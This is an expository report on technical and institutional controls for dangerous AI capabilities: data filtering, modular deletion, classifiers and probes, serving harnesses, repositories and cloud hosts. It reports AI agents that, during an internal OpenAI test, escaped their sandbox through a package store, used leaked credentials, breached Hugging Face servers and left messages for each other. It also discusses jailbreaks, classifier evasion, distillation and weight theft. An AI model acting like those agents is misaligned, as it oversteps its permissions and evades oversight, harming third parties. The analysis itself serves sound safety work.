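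Circuit breaking often stopped models from answering even with the abstract in the prompt, so it covers a weakness of filtering until somebody removes the circuit breaking. The team therefore recommends using the two together. However, every defence they tested failed when they combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

### Later tests

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. A news story about a war may include two sentences on a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole story. Their classifier marked only the relevant tokens, which the training software then hid or ignored. Small models can't do much that is dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and treated biology as knowledge to keep.

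The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two medical exams. After the same refusal training, it refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, so a model can learn to recognise and refuse questions about a subject it does not know well.

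The results on tampering were more mixed. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a modifier must train a model on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as a model treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reported. The two studies used different filters, models and subjects. They also measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering an exam question usually requires the fact.

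A developer might try to do more than leave the material out. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training data, hoping it would crowd out the truth, but found no convincing benefit over filtering, and some of the filtered models got better at the test. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by using the removed medical documents during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, their software took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. The largest model, with about a billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The advantage grew with the size of the model. But 2.09 million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining, so the extra training would be little work for someone modifying the model.

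Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. Scientists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already filter the training data. Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known biological models, were trained without many viral sequences. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, with a greater effect in larger models, but hardly affected most other tasks.

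Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences then restored the lost performance almost completely at every model size. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for a much larger model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so collecting the data is not a major obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues see some promise in restricting access to the most sensitive data, since their models learned little about one family of viruses from the sequences of others. Their tests measured skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody yet knows how that skill relates to the ability to cause harm.

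### GRAM: one model with removable parts

Filtering also gives every user a model with the same gaps in its knowledge. If a developer wants one model for the public and another for a vaccine laboratory, it has to train both, which is very expensive for large models. In July 2026, the technology company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a possible solution called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRAM collects knowledge of each sensitive subject in a part of the model that the developer can delete.

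A language model processes text in layers, and each layer includes a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks, or modules, next to it, one for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of the layer is:

h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E_core is the large general block, and E₁ to E₄ are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

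Each batch of training text has a label. For a batch on virology, the general weights and the virology module both contribute to the model's prediction. The training software then always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general weights. The other modules stay off and unchanged. As a result, much of what the model learns about virology ends up in the virology module. For ordinary text, the software updates the general weights and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.

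Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, written for a general audience, says the general weights are frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. In the main experiment, though, they also learned from about half of the batches of that text. This lets the developer accept less separation in exchange for better performance, but some virology knowledge can then end up in weights that are not deleted.

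Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need 16 training runs to produce the same set.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering using a compute ratio. A model scores 1 if it predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 if it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. They first compared the two methods on children's stories sorted by topic. GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for filtering. On one topic it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. Scores for lost topics stay well above zero because a model that has never read a story about deadlines can still predict most of the ordinary English in one.

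The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data from the start, with little loss on general text. A simpler method, training a model on filtered data and then adding a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) for each subject, did just as well in this test. But GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once, because combining the adapters made the model worse.

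GRAM also did better when half the labels were missing, as they might be in real web data. Its average score on the removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. A filter leaves an unlabelled virology paper in the general data, and the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module already handles that kind of text, so it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from an unlabelled paper. Shilov and colleagues saw the same effect in a forerunner of GRAM. Because no filter catches everything, this tolerance for missing labels may be GRAM's most useful property.

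To test for tampering, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a sample of each removed subject. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, whereas an unlearning method lost most of its effect. But the sample held only about half a million tokens, and *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover some of the removed knowledge. The test compares the methods fairly, but it doesn't show that a GRAM model would withstand serious retraining.

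They repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and with both methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subject. Larger models also recovered less when retrained on the half-million-token sample, partly because it was a smaller share of their training data. Roland and colleagues warn in a summary of the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. The results for the two largest sizes each come from a single run.

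GRAM is early research. Anthropic has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will. All the main results concern how well a model predicts text, and nobody has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions.

A developer releasing open weights would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the file, because users could turn disabled modules back on. The developer could keep the complete model for approved customers of its own service, but anyone who stole that version would also get the sensitive modules.

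### Cyber skill is harder to separate

Virology may be one of the easier subjects to remove from a model. Much of the dangerous detail appears in specialist papers with a distinctive vocabulary, and most users never need it. Breaking into a computer system, by contrast, depends heavily on ordinary programming and on finding mistakes in other people's code, two of the main skills customers want from a model. A developer that removes enough of that knowledge to prevent attacks may be left with a model few customers would buy.

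The GRAM experiment doesn't settle whether dangerous cybersecurity knowledge can be separated from general coding ability. Its cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while the general part of the model was trained on a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers. Roland and colleagues did not test whether it also became worse at finding or exploiting software flaws, and a model that still understands code well might be able to work out much of how to do this without the module. Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

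It is also hard to know what to remove. Filters select text by subject, but a model may gain an ability from text about something else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks training-data filtering among the most durable defences, but warns that research has not established which training content leads to which capabilities. In biology, a developer can at least start from a list of worrying papers, but no comparable list exists for a skill that a model learns from millions of harmless programs.

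### What legitimate researchers lose

A filtered model is also less useful to people with good reasons to ask about the removed subject. In Rathi and Radford's tests, removing medicine slightly lowered scores in biology, though not in other sciences. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model lost more biology than one with filtering alone. In both cases, biology was a neighbouring subject that the researchers were trying to preserve. A scientist working on vaccines or disease surveillance would need the removed material itself, and would find the model much worse.

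That scientist can fine-tune the model on papers from the field or connect it to a library. Filtering prevents neither, so a malicious user could do the same. The developer of a closed model can do better by giving vetted scientists an unfiltered version or access to a restricted database, but this depends on the developer running the model.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, warns that filtering can also suppress any information a developer or government dislikes. Someone who filters a public dataset can also influence the models other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. Users can tell from a refusal that something is being withheld, but a model that never learned about an event may just give a poor answer.

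### Production models and frontier scale

Developers already filter the training data of some widely used models. Besides gpt-oss, Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. But O'Brien and colleagues found no company that had published precise details by 2025 of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. EleutherAI attributes this to competition and fear of copyright lawsuits. Without those details, a buyer can't tell whether a developer's filter resembled the one in *Deep Ignorance* or caught only the most obvious documents.

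The largest language model in any of these controlled studies had 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as the larger gpt-oss model. Filtering may work better in bigger models, since Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Larger models learn more from each example, so Shilov and colleagues warn that a few hazardous documents that slip past the filter could affect them more. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount.

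A direct test would mean training two frontier models that differ only in whether their data includes the dangerous knowledge, then trying hard to restore that knowledge to the model that lacks it. Few organisations could afford to train a second model, and a developer that did would have little commercial use for it.

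## What can the serving harness enforce?

A developer that serves its own model can leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and use the serving harness to control access to it. The harness can stop a request, block an answer, restrict what the model's commands can reach and cut off a customer. The developer can change these controls without retraining the model, but they work only on requests that pass through the harness.

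### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer on the developer's own website asks Larch, the imaginary model from the first section, to find and fix the security flaws in a company's web server. The company's engineer and someone planning a break-in could both make this request in the same words.

The service checks the account first. It may have a record of who is paying, whether the account has broken the rules before and whether anyone has verified the customer's identity. Larch's weights process only text, so they cannot confirm a user's claim that she runs security at a hospital. Anthropic relies on vetting for Claude Mythos 5, which it supplies only to approved organisations. ITPro reported that when the model came out in June 2026, customers with access to its predecessor could upgrade straight away, so their approval carried over.

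An input classifier then checks the request. It receives the same text as Larch and has no more information about the customer's purpose. But the developer trains it for a single task and can replace it without changing Larch, and a user whose wording gets around Larch's refusals still has to get past the classifier.

Next, the harness puts the system prompt in front of the request. In this prompt, the company that built the product can explain that the users are its own engineers and that Larch is allowed to test only two named servers. Nobody could have trained this into the weights, because the product didn't exist when training ended. Larch may still not follow the instruction.

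Larch's reply may be a refusal, an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that scans a server. Before running the command, the permission code checks it against the list of permitted servers. If the command names a third server, the code blocks it, whatever reasons Larch gave. Some products also have another model review the request at this point. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a mode called auto-review has a second model examine any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then either asks the user to confirm the call or blocks it.

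A permitted command can have effects that aren't apparent from its text. For example, it might install a program that tries to contact other machines. The sandbox limits which files and network addresses the program can reach, and it can record each attempt to exceed those limits. Larch receives information about these attempts only if the harness sends it.

An output classifier checks Larch's answer during generation and can stop it mid-sentence. This catches some harmful answers to innocent-looking questions.

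After the model has responded, staff or software can review the logs. They may find that one customer scanned servers at a hundred unrelated companies, a pattern visible only in the log because each scan on its own looks like maintenance. They may also be able to match the log to an attack discovered since. The provider can then suspend the account, which stops that customer until they open another one under a different name.

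### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. Whether a text does harm usually depends on what someone does with it. The model doesn't have this information, and a person with bad intentions can easily hide it. The model must therefore either help everyone who makes a given request or refuse them all.

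Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people a link to a page that steals their passwords. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation is similar, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

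This argument would apply even if nobody could remove or evade a refusal, since the user asks for nothing the model ought to refuse. It also applies to parts of the harness, because a classifier that reads a request for an email about a deadline has no more context than the model does. This is a reason to prefer steps that add information, such as account checks, permissions and log review. Narayanan and Kapoor put even more weight on defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of known malicious sites.

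The argument is weaker when the answer itself is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, including sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised, but not biological weapons. They argue that the information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to avoid ever helping one.

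Newer models make this less convincing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemistry and biology, although Anthropic judges that it falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this kind of danger. If the assessment is right, Mythos 5 offers something that a search engine does not.

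A provider also doesn't need to know each user's purpose if hardly anyone has a good reason to ask. Refusing to write emails would make a model useless, but refusing to explain how to scale up production of a nerve agent inconveniences very few people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think a blanket refusal is worthwhile for nude images, even though a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. The decision for each subject therefore depends on how many legitimate users a refusal would hurt. That number is much higher for general laboratory advice than for a specific weapons recipe, so their argument still holds for the advice.

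The filtered models in the previous section also count against the strongest reading of the claim. A model that never learned a fact can't supply it unaided, no matter who asks, and this limit is a property of its weights. But those models could use the same fact once somebody put it in the prompt, so what they can do still depends on context.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that if most defences belong outside the model, releasing the weights may make little difference to some kinds of misuse. They cite an assessment that found low added risk from open models in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial added risk in fake intimate images. They also said testers should watch for a system that could carry out a whole cyberattack. Models did this in July 2026, so the low estimate for cybersecurity needs redoing.

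### How well do classifiers work?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on classifiers, mostly for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. It permitted explanations of school chemistry, for example, and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of sample requests and answers for each category, including translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards). The researchers trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. After each token, the second classifier estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful, and the service stopped the answer if the estimate crossed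 a threshold.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only its own training as a defense, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With classifiers added, 4.4% did. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that the refusal figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals and could be due to chance.

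People can find attacks that automated tests miss. In a two-month contest, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but they were attacking an early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic opened an improved version to public attack for a week in February 2025. It held for five days, and then four of the 339 participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the public contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

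Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system after finding that users could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the question beside it. Their first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. This cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a small formula that reads the main model's internal activity as it writes:

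p(t) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

Here a(t) is the list of numbers representing the model's internal activity at token t. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the sum is high when the text is heading towards something harmful, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the sum over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not set off the probe. The probe adds almost no computation, because the main model has already computed a(t) to write its answer. In an example with a model of 27 billion weights, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

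When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a raw score before conversion to a probability. The two work better together than alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, a serious breach means that a single method obtained answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

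| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the clearest result. The final design costs about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. A safeguard is much easier to leave on when it adds 1% to the cost than when it adds nearly a quarter.

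Wrongful refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, a figure from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything, and it presumably includes some requests that deserved blocking.

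The reported breach rates also rest on too few breaches to justify their decimal places. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final design over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious breach. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four. The final design is probably better, but the difference could be due to chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for it during the programme. Expert testers outside the programme found some for the third design, after substantial effort with automated tools.

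Even a successful evasion can leave the attacker with worse answers from the model. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worry more about the second result because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers performance less.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's two 2026 releases, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have the same weights. Fable is on general sale with extra classifiers around it, while Mythos goes to vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. The partners initially came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered an earlier model of this class too disruptive for general release with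 any existing safeguards less than three months before it released Fable.

The new classifiers respond to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI models. When one flags a request, the harness can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a flagged request can instead end in a refusal, depending on the setting. With the fallback, a student whose innocent question about encryption is flagged still gets an answer, though from a weaker model.

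In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at writing software exploits, while Fable scored about the same as Opus 4.8. The classifiers therefore removed most of the difference on those tests without changing the weights. Anthropic says the cyber safeguards are extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

The classifiers also flag some harmless requests from ordinary users. By its own account, Anthropic tuned them cautiously, and they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many requests and some of the alarms are correct. But cybersecurity overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so wrongful blocks are likely to be more common there than for nerve agents. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that for Claude Opus 5, a later model, Anthropic also used a probe that reads every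 request, and that the fallback happens less often than with Fable.

The arrangement also lets the developer change safeguards quickly. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the safeguard for frontier AI development so that it passes requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. Every user of the service got the new version without installing anything. Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement for version 5.1 in September, according to that release's *System Card* (2026).

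A model file doesn't record which product it belongs to. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes the safeguards as a layer applied while the model runs, separate from the weights. Anyone who copied the weights behind Fable would therefore have the weights of Mythos.

### What happened when OpenAI switched its safeguards off

In July 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, without being asked to. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. To measure the most the models could do, it ran them without the production classifiers, system prompts and auto-review that surround its commercial products, which left the sandbox as the main control. According to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, the models also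 had reduced cyber refusals.

The sandbox gave the agents no direct internet access, but it let them fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI. They found previously unknown flaws in the store's software and reached the internet through it on 8 July. Some then looked for solutions to their tasks on Hugging Face, using login credentials that other people had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

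The logs had contained earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network scanning. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July the package store crashed, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared login and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were on the internet the next day. Staff reviewing logs can detect activity that controls in the weights can't, but they have to understand the alert and be willing to stop the work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

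OpenAI then tested how the research models would have behaved with production safeguards. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with its production harness and system prompt.

The effect is large, but OpenAI ran the test itself after the incident and describes the experiments as preliminary. The baseline was a model with the lighter, generic system prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models, not a model without instructions. One passage of the report refers to ChatGPT's harness and another to that of Codex, where the tendency fell to less than 1% of the baseline. Neither passage gives the underlying rates, and a fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave a much bigger problem than one from 1% to 0.01%. The word "can" also suggests that the reduction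 was smaller in some settings. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

The figure also combines the effects of the harness and the system prompt. If most of the effect comes from the prompt, the models behaved better because they followed an instruction to stay within bounds. That would be a change in what the models tend to do, and the agents in July showed what they could do when that tendency failed. A low rate may not be enough when many agents run at once, because one that gets out can pass its method on, as the agents did in July by leaving messages for each other in the package store.

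OpenAI reports two other results more relevant to enforcement. It ran auto-review on the records of several July runs and found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. A newer monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both results depend on hindsight, because OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

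The incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The same weights seem to have behaved very differently in different surroundings, so a safety test of the weights alone would have missed a lot. But their essay is mainly about people who misuse a model, and it makes weaker claims about accidents. The July incident involved no malicious user with a hidden purpose. The agents had information showing that the credentials belonged to other people, and better training might have stopped them from using those credentials.

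### Switching a model off for everyone

A provider can also withdraw a model completely. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, reported that it had shut down the whole family of internal research models by 23 July, and ended all training and use of the main model two days later. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had only just identified.

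The US government used the same power in June. Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, citing a possible jailbreak of their cyber safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so on 12 June it disabled the models for everybody. They describe the order as the first use of American export controls on an AI model rather than on chips.

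This revocation was very effective. A directive to one company ended access to two models worldwide, which no order could have done if the weights had been public. Its scope depended on the account check at the start of the chain. Anthropic lacked reliable information about nationality, so it could not cut off only the people the order named and keep serving the rest. American customers lost the models too, as did the organisations that were using Mythos to defend software.

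The government later reversed the decision, but customers had learned that a service they relied on could disappear overnight for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. An open-weight model on a company's own machines would have kept running. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode damaged trust in American AI and pushed customers towards open weights, particularly Chinese ones. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders. Palantir, an American defence contractor, also advised its customers to use open weights to avoid depending on a supplier.

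Some of this evidence is weak. Z.ai can't have trained a model in a day, so the order could have influenced only the timing and advertising of its release. The same commentary shows Chinese open-weight models growing from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, and much of that growth must have come before June. Still, the easier it is for a provider or a government to switch a model off, the more reason a cautious customer has to keep a copy that nobody else can reach.

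### How the harness fails

Some failures come from mistakes in setting up the software. During Anthropic's first classifier contest, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because the classifier itself had worked, testing it alone would have missed the error, so they recommend attacking the whole installation. OpenAI notes in its report that a harness also changes constantly, so a control that worked last month may have a gap today. It plans to have its own models test its defences regularly.

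A provider can reduce the damage from a single flaw by making its controls independent of each other. In the July incident, the package store that the agents needed for legitimate work was also their way out of the sandbox. OpenAI has since put separate network limits on the sandbox and on the wider cluster of machines, so a single flaw should no longer be enough for agents to escape.

Blocking too much can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, closed models refused to help its investigators, who turned to an open-weight model instead. A request to analyse malicious code looks much like a request to write it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Vetting could have solved this if the investigators had already had approved accounts, but an attack leaves little time to apply for one. Strict safeguards on closed models may also encourage defenders to use models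 that have none.

Theft of the weights bypasses the harness. The stolen model still has its trained refusals, which are easy to remove, as the second section showed, but it runs without the classifiers, permissions or logs unless the thief also steals those and chooses to run them. The developer also can't stop a thief by closing an account, as it can with a customer who misbehaves. Every other control in the chain therefore depends on keeping the weights secret. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's files to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

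Distillation can copy much of a model's ability without breaking into the developer's systems. Someone sends the model many requests, saves the answers and trains another model on them. The new model has its own weights, and its owner decides what harness, if any, to put around it. The owner can also leave every refusal out of the training data. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but they deter only people who expect the company to enforce them.

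The harness offers some protection while the copying is under way. A copier who asks Fable about hacking will mostly collect answers from Opus 4.8, so the forbidden skill doesn't pass directly into the copy. Detecting the copying is harder, because a request for a well-written program looks the same whether it comes from a programmer or a copier. The volume and pattern of requests in the logs may reveal a copier, but a copier can hide both by spreading the requests over many accounts, unless the account check links those accounts. Because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, a model trained only on Fable's permitted answers might still become better at hacking.

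## What can hosts, clouds and chips enforce?

A person who downloads a model's weights can leave out any filters that came with them, and the developer has no logs to check or account to close. But the user still needs a source for the file and hardware to run it on, so other companies can intervene where the developer can't. A repository stores the file, a cloud company may run it for people without a suitable computer, and a few firms make the chips.

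### Repositories

Hugging Face is the main repository for open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that it hosted more than two million public models by 2025. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 185 working years, so people can't check them all by hand.

Removing a model's refusals evidently isn't enough to get it taken down from Hugging Face, since thousands of models labeled as lacking safeguards remain on the site, as the second section described. A stricter rule would be hard to write. A ban on all models without trained refusals would also remove models that have been through pretraining but not post-training, which researchers routinely publish and study. If the ban covered only models advertised as lacking safeguards, it would mostly change how models are labeled.

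Developers can also gate a model. On Hugging Face, they can require users to log in, share their contact details and accept terms before downloading it, and can approve or reject each request. This gives them a list of who downloaded the file. But gating is optional, and someone who removes a model's safety controls in order to distribute the result has no reason to gate it. Gating also fails once one approved user shares the file. Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network.

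A repository can delete a model, which stops new downloads from that page, but copies under other accounts are harder to find. In the wide search described in the second section, compressed copies of stripped models outnumbered the originals by more than two to one. Software can find exact duplicates by comparing a fingerprint computed from each file, but compression changes the numbers in the file and therefore the fingerprint. To find compressed copies, the repository would have to test how each suspect model behaves or trust its label. It also cannot remove mirrors, which are copies on other sites. Some of those sites are abroad, such as ModelScope, a repository run by the Chinese company Alibaba.

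People disagree about how much mirrors matter. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that criminals could not easily get a model that the US government had outlawed, because they would need a platform like Hugging Face or a server at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach all of these. The article predicts that a ban would drive such models underground and that ordinary companies would avoid them. According to the article, the enforcement problem is offshore facilities, which American law cannot reach.

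The argument is convincing for ordinary companies but too strong for criminals, who can use a file-sharing network or a copy saved before the ban. Still, many people choose what is most convenient, and far fewer of them would use a file that is hard to find, slow to download and possibly infected with malware than one on Hugging Face. A repository's rules can therefore reduce casual use of stripped models but can't eliminate the models.

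### Cloud companies

Cloud companies have more power over an open-weight model the larger it is. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a home computer. But a model with a trillion weights, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, would take up about 520 gibibytes even if it were compressed as much as the larger gpt-oss model. An H100 data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user would need seven of them just to store the weights, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. Most people who want to use a model that large will pay someone else to run it.

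Cloud companies offer two ways to run a model, which give them very different control. In a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, the company runs the model, so it can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, though it may let customers opt out of the filter. Cloud companies also rent out bare machines, on which customers can load any software and weights they like, including a model whose safety controls have been removed. The company knows who pays for these machines and how many chips they use, but it normally has no part in the exchange between the customer and the model. A customer who wants to avoid the managed service's filter can rent a machine from the same company and run the model without it.

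Contract terms can forbid harmful use in both cases, but on a rented machine the company will rarely learn of a breach unless somebody complains. Identity checks also have limits, because the information a cloud company needs to collect payment is not enough to judge a customer's intentions. Even Anthropic, which runs its own models, could not sort its users by nationality when the government told it to in June.

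Competition weakens a host's rules further. Only companies with the developer's agreement can offer a closed model, but many companies can host the same open-weight model, subject to its licence. A customer refused by one host can try another, and a marketplace such as OpenRouter makes switching easy. A host therefore loses business if its filter annoys legitimate customers, while a malicious customer needs to find only one host without a filter.

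Hosted use of open-weight models is large. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts Chinese models at roughly 61% of the text that OpenRouter handled in mid-2026, and the best-known Chinese models are open-weight. OpenRouter counts only hosted use, so its figures can't show what share of people rely on hosts.

Any given model also depends less on hosts over time. Gomes cites estimates that AI hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year, which would halve the cost of a suitable machine in about two years. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models at home, and a model that needs a data centre today may run in an office in a few years. But developers keep releasing larger models, so the clouds will probably keep control over the newest and most capable ones, which worry governments most.

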